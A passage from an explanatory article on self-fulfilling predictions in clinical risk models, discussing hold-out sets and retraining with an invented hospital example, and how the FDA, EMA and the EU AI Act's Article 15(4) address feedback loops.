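The benefit depends on how the hold-out patients are treated without the score. Liley and colleagues assume that they get no intervention, but real doctors go on treating people by their own judgement. If the invented hospital held out 1,000 patients a year, doctors would again send 90% of those with asthma to intensive care, and the hold-out records would show a risk of 6.5% for asthma and 7.6% for the others, as before. A developer who retrained only on these records would rebuild the first model each year, and the hospital would have its worst result, close to 848 deaths, every year instead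 of every other year. The hold-out patients are still valuable for comparison, because about 6.5% of those with asthma would die, against 20% of the asthma patients the model scored. To use the hold-out patients for training, the developer still has to include the treatment and deal with confounding.

Liley and colleagues raise the ethical objection that people in the hold-out set lose any benefit of the score. In the invented hospital, if the second model is in use, which leads to 738 deaths per 10,000 patients, leaving 1,000 patients to usual care causes about one extra death a year. If the first model is in use, the hold-out prevents about ten deaths a year. Before anyone knows which kind of model they have, being left out isn't clearly a disadvantage. Once the evidence shows that the score helps, the case for a large hold-out set weakens, and the hospital could shrink it.

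Withholding treatment from some patients at random, so that the records always show their untreated risk, would be much harder to defend. If 100 asthma patients were left on the ward each year, about 15 more of them would die, and giving their places to other patients would save only four. A hospital could instead randomize only patients for whom doctors are unsure the treatment helps, but it would then learn nothing new about patients like those with asthma.

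Liley and colleagues also describe a way to update without a hold-out set, in which staff keep using the old score and also act on a new one that predicts the remaining risk. Each score keeps its meaning because the conditions under which it was trained still hold. But the amount of care needed can grow with each update, and this part of their paper was not peer reviewed.

### What regulators ask for

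Van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency. Both agencies recommend monitoring AI models after release, but they focus on predictive performance, which can't rule out a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. The researchers would also monitor treatment decisions and patient outcomes, although comparing the periods before and after deployment can make it hard to separate the model's effect from other changes. They regard a cluster randomised trial as the best test.

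The American agency also proposed letting developers update models without a new approval each time, as long as they had a plan for monitoring performance. Liley and colleagues say this approach could be seriously flawed, given the effects retraining can have. Treating every update as a new product requires a fresh evaluation but makes updates slow and expensive. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) argues that regulators, developers and users all take on new responsibilities when predictions influence outcomes, and that research on algorithmic fairness has largely neglected these responsibilities.

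The European Union's AI Act mentions the problem. Article 15(4) applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into use. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", which the Act calls feedback loops, and must address any that remain with suitable measures. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as some tools that assess the risk of reoffending, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

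The rule fits the invented hospital's yearly retraining fairly well, though a developer might argue that a model replaced once a year doesn't "continue to learn". It fits the radiotherapy example badly, because that model never changes after release and so isn't learning from its own effects, yet patients with fast-growing tumours still die sooner because of it.
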